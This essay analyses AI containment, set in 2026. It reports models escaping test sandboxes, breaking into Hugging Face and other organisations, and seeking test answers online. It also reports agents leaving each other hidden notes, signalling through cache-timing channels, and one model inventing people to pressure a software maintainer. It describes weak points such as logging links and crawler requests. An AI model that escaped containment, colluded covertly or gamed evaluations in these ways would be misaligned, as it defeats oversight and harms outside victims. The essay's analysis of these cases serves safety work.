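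Anthropic's changes to training address a cause of the problem that training offline would not remove. If an environment rewards a model for getting around a blocked tool, training makes that behaviour more common, and this can happen as easily on saved pages as on live ones. The model may then do the same in a later evaluation or a customer's system, where a workaround has real effects.

Anthropic also plans to review transcripts from web-enabled evaluations, internal agent use and training environments. Its restriction is weaker evidence than OpenAI's that frontier models can be trained offline, because Anthropic could run every evaluation on saved pages and still train models on live ones. But it shows that a second leading developer thought it could learn enough from internal tests with less live access.

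### The tests that are hardest to move offline

Some professional testers defend OpenAI's exception for certain evaluations. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), some security experts argue that isolating a model may hide what it can do. Dan Lahav, who runs the testing company Irregular, wants certain tests to be "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario", with controlled access to realistic online environments that may include the internet.

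Testing a model offline as a safety precaution could lead testers to underestimate the danger of releasing it. Suppose researchers publish a flaw in a popular mail server on Monday, and on Wednesday a tester examines a model that can read only web pages saved the previous month. The model fails to break into the test server because it cannot read about the flaw, but an attacker with the same model and a live browser could succeed that afternoon.

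The tester can fix this case by adding Monday's disclosure to the saved pages. That works when the tester knows what an attacker would look up, but a very capable model may use sources that no tester thought to save. Lahav's argument is therefore strongest for tests meant to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. It is a much weaker argument for live access in ordinary training, where the developer chooses the skills and can write tasks that the saved pages support.

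The word "controlled" is important because Irregular's configuration mistakes had let models onto the internet during some evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these accidents from a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions online. A better sandbox would help with the accidents, but a tester who deliberately gives a model access has to decide which real systems it may touch, and the owners of those systems may not know that they are part of a test.

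### A confined model in a connected building

A model can be trained without internet access in a data centre that still has outside connections. Diario TI reports that OpenAI says the system isn't completely separated from outside networks, because running and monitoring experiments requires some connections. According to Business Standard, OpenAI kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Metrics show engineers whether a run is going well, logs record what happened, and authentication confirms that the person or program asking for access has permission.

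In his warning to *Fortune* about moving research teams into the data centres, Steven Adler was talking about removing those connections as well. Researchers normally start runs from their offices, read error messages, correct code and restart whatever failed. If no cable leaves the building, someone has to do each of these jobs inside or carry a disk in or out.

That is a good reason to doubt that companies will air-gap their training clusters soon, but it is not an objection to OpenAI's arrangement. The two measures also protect against different failures:

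| | Blocking the model's access | Air-gapping the building |
|---|---|---|
| What stops a request to a real website | Software rules and network equipment | The lack of any connection |
| Effect of a configuration mistake | May open a route to the internet | Cannot open a network route without new equipment or a cable |
| How researchers work | Remotely, through restricted services | Inside the building, or by carrying data in and out |
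| What stays exposed | Every service that still has a connection | People, portable disks and whatever output they take away |

The connected services are the weak point in the cheaper arrangement. OpenAI had its own models attack the research environment, and they found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", as quoted in Business Standard. OpenAI says it has since patched the software and tightened the network. But a logging service that accepts data from a sandbox and also has a route to the outside can still become an unintended bridge between the two.

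A developer could choose a compromise such as a data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. If the diode points outward, engineers elsewhere can read logs but cannot send commands back, and the model could still hide a message in the logs. If it points inward, engineers can send instructions and new data but have to enter the building to see the results. Either choice limits how the model can communicate with the outside, but also removes some of the convenience that Adler worried about losing.

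### What OpenAI paid

OpenAI wrote on 18 August that meeting the new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure, but said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned frontier run was still on hold. Many tasks involving Astra, its most capable model at the time, were also waiting to move into the new environments. The two-week pause and the September pause together interrupted frontier work for about 25 days, though they did not stop exactly the same work.

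Only part of that time should be attributed to the offline world. A company whose agents had just broken into another firm's computers would probably have stopped some work to investigate, even if it planned to restore live access afterwards. OpenAI also used the August pause to expand its monitoring. Part of the delay therefore resulted from the incident, and the earlier comparison counts that part as a loss from not having an adequate box. Another part resulted from building a better box.

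OpenAI estimated that monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, with wide variation between tasks. A developer with live access would need this monitoring at least as much, so most of that 20% would remain if OpenAI reconnected its models. The compute used for red-teaming is more clearly due to containment. Diario TI cites an estimate that the red-teaming campaign against OpenAI's own infrastructure used hundreds of billions of tokens, and OpenAI has reserved computing power to continue it.

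Whether these expenses are prohibitive depends partly on how many runs share them. Let $F$ be the one-time cost of building the offline environment, $v$ the additional cost of each run inside it, and $n$ the number of runs. The average containment cost per run is

$$\bar{K} = \frac{F}{n} + v.$$

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that the environment costs $200 million to build and $5 million extra per run. A company that uses it once pays $205 million, but over 40 runs the average falls to $10 million per run. Any such project will look expensive in its early months because the company pays most of the fixed cost $F$ before it gets much use from the environment. The average rises again if each new generation of models finds a way out and forces another rebuild.

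Having more people involved raises $v$ because, as the anonymous OpenAI security engineer pointed out on X, thousands of researchers keep changing the training environments. If 2,000 researchers each change one environment a week, they make 104,000 changes a year. If one in 10,000 of those changes accidentally opens a route to the outside, the company has to catch about ten such mistakes each year.

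A company therefore needs checks that don't rely on every researcher remembering the rules, such as a network that blocks outside connections by default. These checks slow people down when a legitimate task needs something new. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the engineer still considered the problem tractable, a part of the post that is easy to miss in the argument over whether sandboxing is simple.

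### What a saved web leaves out

Saved pages go out of date. OpenAI sells a version of offline search to ChatGPT customers. On its help page, OpenAI recommends the feature for stable research on public pages and advises against it for work that needs up-to-the-minute information, guaranteed access to a page or audit-grade evidence. A customer who asks for a particular web address may get nothing if OpenAI hasn't stored that page.

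These limits matter less in training, because the developer picks the questions. A customer wants today's exchange rate. A trainer can ask for the rate on a date that the saved pages cover, and the model still learns how to find an exchange rate. Missing pages are more awkward. Suppose the store contains 95% of the pages that models try to open, and a task requires ten of them. If the gaps fall at random, the chance that all ten are available is

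$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

At 99% coverage it rises to about 90%. A developer can check beforehand that each task has at least one complete route to its answer, but a model that takes an unexpected route may still need a page that wasn't saved. Training could then teach it to prefer well-known sites simply because the developer was more likely to have saved them.

Interactive services are harder to store than articles. A train company's site with 500 stations and 60 days of timetables can produce about 15 million different search results, even before the passenger chooses a time or a seat. Nobody would save all those pages, so a closed copy has to generate them on request and record which seats the model has booked. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach, running working websites on the researchers' own machines, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a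 site where programmers share code. A model can post, buy and edit there without affecting any outside service.

Real websites often behave in ways that the builders of simulated copies don't expect. A live site might add a pop-up, reject a foreign telephone number or go down halfway through a purchase. Another user might reply rudely or try to trick the agent. Developers can add problems like these to a simulation, but only the ones that someone has thought of or recorded. An agent trained only on copies without such problems may do badly when it first uses a live site.

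A stored web also has advantages for training. Reinforcement learning compares many attempts at the same task, and a live page may change between attempts. The developer then can't tell whether a higher score came from a better model or an easier page. Saved pages don't change, which also gives testers the repeatability that Babcock and colleagues wanted. The developer can let the model make thousands of mistakes on a copy of a government form and penalise each one. On the live form, even one mistaken submission is unacceptable. During one of Anthropic's test runs, for example, a Claude model sent a police department a tip containing invented information.

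### Models trained on substitutes for the web

How much performance an offline model loses has to be tested, and UNN and Infocom both treat the answer as unknown for OpenAI's system. Research on smaller models suggests that a simulated website can teach skills that carry over to the real web. In *WebShop* (2022), Yao, Chen and colleagues built a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products and trained models to find the item that a written instruction described. Their best model succeeded in 29% of tasks, compared with 59% for human experts. The models could also find suitable products on the live Amazon and eBay sites without further training, although both sites looked different from the mock one.

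*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to search by replacing the search engine with a second language model, which wrote the documents returned for each query. Some documents were useful and others were not, and the share of poor ones increased as training went on. A simulator with 7 billion parameters produced search skills comparable to those from training with a real search engine, and one with 14 billion produced better ones. The researchers put the cost of about 64,000 queries at roughly $587 with a real search engine and $71 with the larger simulator.

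This result weakens the assumption that live tools are always quick and inexpensive to use. A real search engine charges for queries, limits how many a customer can send and returns results that can change from day to day. However, the tests in *ZeroSearch* were mostly factual questions, and a simulator can only draw on what it learned in training or make things up. It would be poorly suited to training a model to find recent papers or detect disagreements between real sources.

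Zheng, Fu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *DeepResearcher* (2025). They trained a model with live web searches and compared it with models trained by reinforcement learning to search a fixed collection of documents. Their model scored up to 7.2 percentage points higher, and they argued that training on the real web is fundamental to building a capable research agent. On the live web, the model had to deal with irrelevant results, slow responses and information spread over several sites.

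The 7.2 points are the largest gap *DeepResearcher* reports, not the average, and the competing systems differed in more than their source of documents. A fixed collection of encyclopaedia articles is also a much poorer substitute for the live web than a large saved portion of it, which preserves the clutter along with the useful pages. *DeepResearcher* is good evidence that training on a small, orderly collection hurts performance, but it does not show how much of that loss a store on OpenAI's scale would recover. All these experiments used models far weaker than the ones OpenAI now trains, and a stronger model might adapt to the real web more easily or depend more on the rare situations that a copy leaves out.

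OpenAI's decision to resume training on saved pages gives some indirect evidence about frontier models. The company sells agents that browse and operate apps, so it would soon suffer if models trained offline performed badly for customers. Its decision suggests that it expects the loss in performance to be tolerable. But it had also just had two embarrassing security incidents, and might have accepted a substantial loss for a while.

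### Open data and a closed connection

OpenAI has separated open data from live tools, which the expediency argument treats as one choice. Its models still learn from text that came from the internet, and the offline world is made of web pages, but OpenAI has withdrawn a running model's ability to send requests to other people's computers. Of the four boundaries, it left the first open, closed the second as far as its sandbox holds, closed most of the third and left the fourth to customers.

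This refutes the claim that no serious project would train a frontier model in a box. The box is less strict than those in earlier proposals, though. Cannell wanted agents that had never heard of computers, and Babcock and colleagues wanted a container that would hold even if the AI was much cleverer than expected. OpenAI's models have knowledge of sandboxes and some of the strongest hacking skills of any AI, and they run in a building with connections to the outside, so the arrangement depends on its barriers much more than a simbox would.

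It also depends on how the developer refreshes the saved web. A crawler has to visit real sites to collect new pages. If it fetched the pages that models had requested but not found, which is the obvious way to improve the collection, it would reopen their connection to the internet. A model could request a nonexistent page with a message in its address, and the crawler would deliver the message to the site's owner on its next run. To keep the box closed, the developer has to choose new pages independently of the models' requests.

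## Have isolated training and test environments held?

A model escaped OpenAI's offline environment on 20 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that other models had left a test sandbox and broken into Hugging Face. By then, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had also entered real organisations' computers during tests that should have been offline.

| Date (2026) | Developer | Isolation intended? | What was affected | What changed |
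|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to July | Anthropic | Yes | Systems of three organisations | Stopped its cyber evaluations, halted training for a time, expanded monitoring and checks on suppliers |
| May | Google | Yes | Systems of three companies | Its testing partner, Irregular, changed its testing process |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | Yes, apart from one connection for installing software | Hugging Face's production systems and accounts on four other services | Greater isolation and monitoring, then no live internet access in frontier training |
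| 25–28 July | Anthropic and OpenAI models, tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | No | An open-source project and its maintainers; AISI found no resulting harm | AISI must now justify internet access for each test |
| Disclosed 4 August | OpenAI, tested by Irregular | Yes | One real website | OpenAI began reviewing its approach to outside testing |
| Disclosed early August | Meta | Yes | One company | Irregular says it has fixed all known faults |
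| 20 September | OpenAI | Yes | A model got out of the offline world | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models while it made repairs |

### Two readings of the record

One reading is that isolation fails against capable models. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the testing organisation Palisade Research, said the July breach "suggests that we don't know how to reliably control these models", according to ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026). He thinks the models understood that OpenAI did not want them to leave and left anyway. In November, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, said the agents had also taken control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

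The other reading is that most of the failures came from misconfiguration or from connections kept for convenience, and that better engineering can remove both. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) attributes a similar view to industry critics, who blame security lapses at the companies. The companies also have a reason to prefer this explanation, because a wrong setting sounds easier to fix than a model that doesn't follow instructions.

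### One fault behind four disclosures

The tests at Irregular fit the engineering explanation best. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used the company, and each had a model that was supposed to be offline but could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CNN, which the software developer Willison quoted on his blog. Irregular denied that there had been a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

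An Irregular spokesperson said the Google case had the same cause as the others, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The four disclosures therefore largely describe one fault at a shared supplier, so counting them as four separate failures overstates the evidence. They also provide little information about how well a sandbox contains a model, because the models didn't have to break out of one to get online.

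But the fault lasted for months. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic looked for the fault because of the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic made the open connection more dangerous by telling Claude, in the prompts, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude therefore mistook the real systems it came across for part of the exercise. Mythos 5 recognised that one of its actions would be a real attack if the internet was real, but concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. Telling a model that nothing around it is real removes some of the protection that its training might provide if containment fails.

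The models also responded differently when they noticed something was wrong. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three Claude models, recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on, while an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic thinks this may mean that newer models behave better, but it warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not designed as an experiment.

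Google's Gemini also stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google cited this as evidence that its safety measures had worked and as its reason for not announcing the incidents, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. But the isolation had failed, because Gemini had entered all three companies' systems before it stopped. Its training may have limited the damage.

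### The July breach and the September escape

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to blame on a mistake. OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet access, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in the company's internal package service, according to OpenAI (2026). They were looking for the answers to the test they were taking.

However, OpenAI had kept the connection to that service for convenience, so the case also supports the engineering explanation. If the company had copied the packages onto the test machines beforehand and removed the connection, the same flaw would not have allowed the breach. The breach is strong evidence against relying on a sandbox with one guarded connection, but much weaker evidence against an air gap, which none of the environments in the table had.

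OpenAI was also slow to notice what its models were doing. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that its agents had been leaving one another notes for months on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

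Babcock and colleagues' rule against communication between parallel tests matters more as the number of agents grows, and more than 1,000 escaped in July. Suppose each of 1,000 agents, working alone, has one chance in 1,000 of finding a way out. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

If the agents can exchange messages, one success may be enough for all of them.

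OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). A more secure network might have contained the agents, but they would still have tried to escape.

The September escape, nominally an engineering failure because it involved a misconfiguration, is the most discouraging case for anyone who expects engineering to solve the problem. OpenAI had tightened its training environments after the July attack, at considerable cost, and a model still found a mistake before the engineers did.

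The two readings are closer than they look, because a misconfiguration leads to an escape only if a model finds and uses it. Let $f$ be the number of such faults that appear in a year and $g$ the chance that a model exploits a given fault before somebody repairs it. The expected number of escapes per year is

$$E = f \times g.$$

With ten faults a year and a weak model that exploits 1% of them, a company can expect one escape per decade. If a stronger model exploits half of them, the company can expect five escapes per year, and it would have to cut faults to one every five years to return to one escape per decade. Better engineering reduces the number of faults, and faster detection reduces the share that models exploit. More capable models increase that share, so engineering that was good enough in 2024 may not be good enough for the models of 2026.

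OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to lower $g$. Forlini reports that it should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they have to pause the run.

### How many runs stayed contained?

Public reports mostly describe failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how often containment held. Anthropic came closest to providing a rate. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems.

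This rate does not measure the chance that a sandbox fails, because Anthropic counted break-ins, and a run in which Claude went online and did no harm would not be among the six. The total may also include many runs in which the connection was properly closed. The six runs were not independent, since they came from only three test scenarios, four of them from the same one. Even if the rate were right, a developer that ran a million such tests would have about 43 break-ins.

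OpenAI's July disclosure gives no comparable total. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but their 91-page report covered only 7 to 13 July because OpenAI had asked for that period (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says the behaviour behind the attack emerged more than two months before the attack.

Some failures became public only because journalists found them. According to Nolan (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and OpenAI did not disclose it until Reuters reported it. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the Google cases four months after they happened. Other victims may not know that a model was responsible, or that anyone broke in at all. The record therefore probably undercounts the failures, and it leaves out nearly all the runs in which isolation worked. It shows that closed environments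 fail, and sometimes why, but not how often.

### Should a test sandbox have internet access?

After these breaches, some security specialists proposed giving test sandboxes more internet access. Sandboxes have been isolated for a generation to protect everyone outside them. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) reports that in August the specialists were debating whether tests of AI models should have a controlled connection. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argued for realistic tests. Federico Charosky, who founded the security firm Quorum Cyber, thought developers were already testing models on the internet, whether or not anyone intended it.

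Lahav has a commercial interest in the answer. *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* (Holmes) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular to test their models. If connected sandboxes became normal, Irregular could sell more realistic tests, and its accidental connections might look less serious. The argument could still be correct. Irregular is also writing a white paper on how to contain such tests, according to OpenAI (2026).

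The experts who want stricter isolation also have something to sell. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, as saying "you need true air gap so that these agents can't jump". Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl agreed that developers should consider an air gap. Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology said the industry needs a safe place to test models and that his company provides one.

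Until July, AISI, which has no testing service to promote, routinely gave models internet access in its cyber tests so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, but in none of the other five models' 44 runs combined.

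In the worst run, Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a volunteer who maintained open-source software into accepting harmful code. The volunteer refused. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic later found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that the developers were real.

None of the agents tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, but they may have had no need to. AISI accepts part of the blame because its instructions didn't say how the agents were allowed to use the internet, and in some runs an error in the task made it appear that no permitted solution existed. These faults make the 8% rate a poor guide to other tests. AISI nevertheless decided to stop giving agents internet access by default, and it is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a run.

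An internet connection can also make a test less accurate, although the case for realism assumes that it makes the test more accurate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the problems in a test and, with internet access, finds the answers to half of the rest. Its score rises to 70%, but it is no better at breaking into systems with no published solution.

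The testers could also have given AISI's agents their tools without an internet connection by storing a large collection of them in the sandbox. When a test does need the live internet, the tester and the developer get a better measurement, but people like the volunteer, who had not agreed to take part, bear the risk.

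## Does containment survive competition and release?

A developer whose box works still has rivals, and it eventually takes the model out of the box to sell it. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against boxing on the grounds of competition. They expect that if one company kept its AI tightly constrained, a more reckless developer's AI would end up in control of the future.

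### Two weeks against a seven-week lead

OpenAI's pauses give a rough idea of how far a developer might fall behind. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, models that take the lead in 2026 keep it for a median of about seven weeks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months.

| Pause at OpenAI in 2026 | Share of a seven-week lead | Share of a four-month gap |
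|---|---|---|
| August, 14 days | 29% | 11% |
| September, 11 days | 22% | 9% |
| Both, 25 days | 51% | 20% |

Each pause is less than a third as long as a typical lead. Together, they would use only about a fifth of the gap to open-weight models.

The comparison is rough because the pauses are gaps in training, whereas Epoch AI's figures compare finished models. A two-week pause may delay a release by less than two weeks if researchers use the time for other work, or by much more if later work depends on the paused run. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI described the August pause, so 14 days understates the disruption. But Anthropic also halted some training during the year, so OpenAI lost less ground to at least one rival. A leading model can also lose its place to a newer model from the same company, which does the company no harm.

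A seven-week median is also consistent with both sides of the argument. Leads are short enough that a company could lose first place through a delay of a few weeks, but it can expect another chance with its next model. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction requires a lead that becomes permanent, for example because one company's AI improves its own successors faster than anyone else can catch up. If that happened, a two-week delay at the wrong moment could matter more than all the earlier delays.

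A pause ends, but isolation can also slow down everyday work. Suppose it makes every project take a fraction $s$ longer. Work that would have taken $T$ weeks then finishes $sT$ weeks late, and the developer has used up a lead of $g$ weeks after

$$T = \frac{g}{s}.$$

A seven-week lead lasts for 140 weeks' worth of work with a 5% slowdown, and for 28 with a 25% slowdown. A developer should therefore worry less about a single pause than about a box that slows its researchers every day. OpenAI's August post gives no percentage from which to calculate $s$.

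### When one company isolates alone

The earlier calculation of whether a box is worth its cost left out business lost to rivals. If $S$ is the value of that business, a company that isolates its models alone comes out ahead only when

$$K + S < (p_{\text{live}} - p_{\text{box}})\,H.$$

In the earlier example of a company that had just seen a rival's incident, isolation cost $50 million and saved an expected $80 million. Suppose two such companies compete, and if only one isolates, it loses $100 million of business to the other. The table shows one company's gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with both staying online.

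| | Rival isolates | Rival stays online |
|---|---|---|
| Company isolates | +30 | −70 |
| Company stays online | +100 | 0 |

Each company earns more by staying online whatever its rival does, so both stay online and gain nothing, even though each would have gained $30 million if both had isolated. If only $20 million of business moved, each would earn more by isolating whatever its rival did, and the companies wouldn't need an agreement. The result changes at $30 million, the net saving from the box. Competition therefore prevents containment only if a company would lose enough customers because of the delay, and nobody outside these companies knows how many it would lose.

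In August, OpenAI went ahead with a pause largely alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its safety guardrails already prevented the misbehaviour that might require such a pause. By October, both companies had restricted live access, though at different stages of development. This is evidence that competition does not always prevent a company from isolating its models, but both companies acted after embarrassing incidents, when their estimates of $p_{\text{live}}$ were probably at their highest. Axios noted that both were slowing some releases but neither was stopping. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* expressed doubt that OpenAI's restraint would last under commercial pressure.

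### After the model leaves the box

Once the model is released, customers can connect it to their email, code and browsers. It is then no longer contained, so containment can't permanently protect the world from it, but a developer that wanted containment for testing has already had most of the benefit.

Part of that benefit is protection from unfinished models. Companies often have not deployed safeguards internally, according to Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Staff may therefore be using a model with fewer protections than customers will get. If that model misbehaves, a box limits the damage when its developer knows least about it.

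The box also gives the developer time to act on what it finds. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, it planned more testing and stronger security before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A developer can then release the model only to selected partners, so that it has only a few known users to watch. The developer can also withdraw the model if something goes wrong, as long as the model runs on the developer's own servers.

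Testing can't establish that a released model will behave well, partly because customers use it so much more than testers do. Suppose a model completes $n$ independent test runs without a serious unauthorised action. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A model that completes 100,000 test runs without a serious unauthorised action could still take one as often as once in about 33,000 runs. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, it could take as many as 300 such actions daily. The developer would need 30 million clean runs to bring that limit down to one a day.

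Even this assumes that the tests resemble customers' tasks and that the model behaves the same when it detects a test. Once a model reads real email, any stranger can email it instructions. Testers can imitate the tricks people already use, but not those invented after release.

The developer can still restrict a released model, for instance by requiring approval before it spends money or by running its code in a sandbox. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi predicts that competition will erode such restrictions. He expects companies to remove people from the process once they no longer contribute to the work, and to give AI systems more autonomy because each increase makes sense on its own. This is most plausible for routine tasks where an approval step slows the customer down and rarely catches a problem.

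### Products that stay offline

Some customers want an isolated model. In 2024, Microsoft put GPT-4 on a network with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies. In August 2025, Google announced that its Gemini models were generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can run without a connection to Google or the internet.

These customers want isolation mainly to protect their secrets, but it also contains the model. A commercial product can therefore close the fourth boundary, access after release. This is a counterexample to the claim in the expediency argument that connected products earn more, at least for customers who would not buy a connected one.

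An air gap has drawbacks after release. The developer can't monitor the model, so the customer has to, perhaps with less expertise. Corrections arrive on a disk that somebody has to check first, so a model with a known fault may stay in use for weeks. The isolated network may also contain some of the country's most sensitive files and systems, and the air gap doesn't protect them from a model that has permission to use them.

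The staff also act on what the model tells them, as Alice did in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. An air-gapped product therefore best suits work such as summarising documents, where a person can compare the result with the originals.

### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over where the model runs. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy the file, connect the model to whatever tools they like and keep using it even if the developer later withdraws it. Fortune's *Anthropic Mythos cybersecurity capabilities highlight problem of AI's concentration of power* (2026) reports a warning from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, that users can also remove safety guardrails, such as filters that block malicious requests. A developer can repair a filter for every customer at once if the model runs only on its own servers, but it can't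 repair copies on other people's machines.

Containing open-weight models is already a problem. Information Age's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has benchmark scores comparable to those of the industry leaders and costs far less to run. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a sandbox based on the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework and copied the answers to an evaluation from the code-sharing site GitHub. Moonshot could tighten its own test environment in response, but not those that other people build for the model.

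Open weights also limit how long a leading company's containment can protect everyone else. If the gap stays at about four months, anyone will be able to download a model of similar ability four months after a company releases a carefully contained one, and run it without containment. If the company spends two more months testing its finished model before release, and open-weight developers keep to their schedule, open equivalents will appear only two months after the release. Those months are still useful for repairing vulnerable software or preparing for misuse, but a developer can't extend them indefinitely by being more careful with its own model.

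However, open weights also let users build stricter boxes. Customers of a hosted model have to send their data to the developer's servers, but anyone who downloads the weights, such as a hospital or a bank, can run the model on a computer with no connection to anything. Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and 48 other companies to make open-weight models normal. It similarly argues that such models "enable cyber defence while protecting data", as quoted in Information Age. But once the weights are published, each user decides whether to contain the model, and the users most likely to cause harm have the least reason to do so.

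### What would make isolation general practice?

A rule that made both companies in the example isolate would give each the $30 million gain. A government could also use liability to get both to isolate. If fines and damages raised the expected saving of isolation from $80 million to $200 million, a company would gain $50 million by isolating even if its rival did not. Either approach needs a rule that companies can't easily satisfy while staying connected.

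The strictest proposal comes from a non-binding open letter by AI and cybersecurity researchers, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They want organisations that develop, deploy or test models with hacking abilities to disconnect them from the internet by default at first. InfoCom counted 499 signatures. For models that stay connected, the signatories say organisations should consider how poorly anyone can predict the models' behaviour when deciding what to allow. UA.News' *More than 200 experts urge isolating cyber-capable AI models from the internet* reports that they also want an international body to set containment standards, and companies to report their containment failures to it.

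OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should have to produce safety cases that include containment. Anthropic's *Safety cases* adopts the UK institute's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to decisions to develop a system, including training it, as well as decisions to deploy it, so safety cases can also cover work before release.

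Such a requirement would make developers defend their containment, but not necessarily isolate anything. A company could argue that live access is safe because it monitors every request. The outcome would depend on who judged the case and how much risk they accepted. OpenAI would also have a commercial reason to favour a strict standard, since it has already paid for its offline world and some of its rivals have not.

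In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, OpenAI says that attacks by its own agents now form part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed. The agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". A route may still exist that is difficult to exploit or would set off an alarm. The agents did find ways out of virtual machines, and they could signal to one another by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load, a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. Each new model needs a new safety case, because a stronger model may find a route that these agents missed.

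**Article 55 of the EU AI Act** is already law. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. As TNW summarises it, these providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The cybersecurity duty covers the model and its physical infrastructure, so it is better suited to stopping intruders and thieves than to stopping a model from escaping. A provider may use an air gap to meet this duty, but the article does not require one.

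Under the same article, providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development. A regulator could argue that a company breaches this duty by training a model with exceptional hacking skills on a poorly isolated network. That would be an interpretation of a general duty, and companies could propose other safeguards. Enforcement may also be limited. TNW put the enforcement unit at roughly 36 people and reported on 25 August that no European authority had publicly said it had been notified of the year's breaches.

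Companies may also focus their legal compliance work on finished products. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the EU rules and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, describes processes for models deployed externally. It extends them to internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, and OpenAI's offline training rule concerns models at a still earlier stage. When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework, it said that its practices beyond the legal requirements are in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary.

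According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' voluntary safety policies set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are insufficient. The policies permit isolation as one safeguard among several. *All the labs AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists "architectural containment" alongside alignment training, monitoring and access controls.

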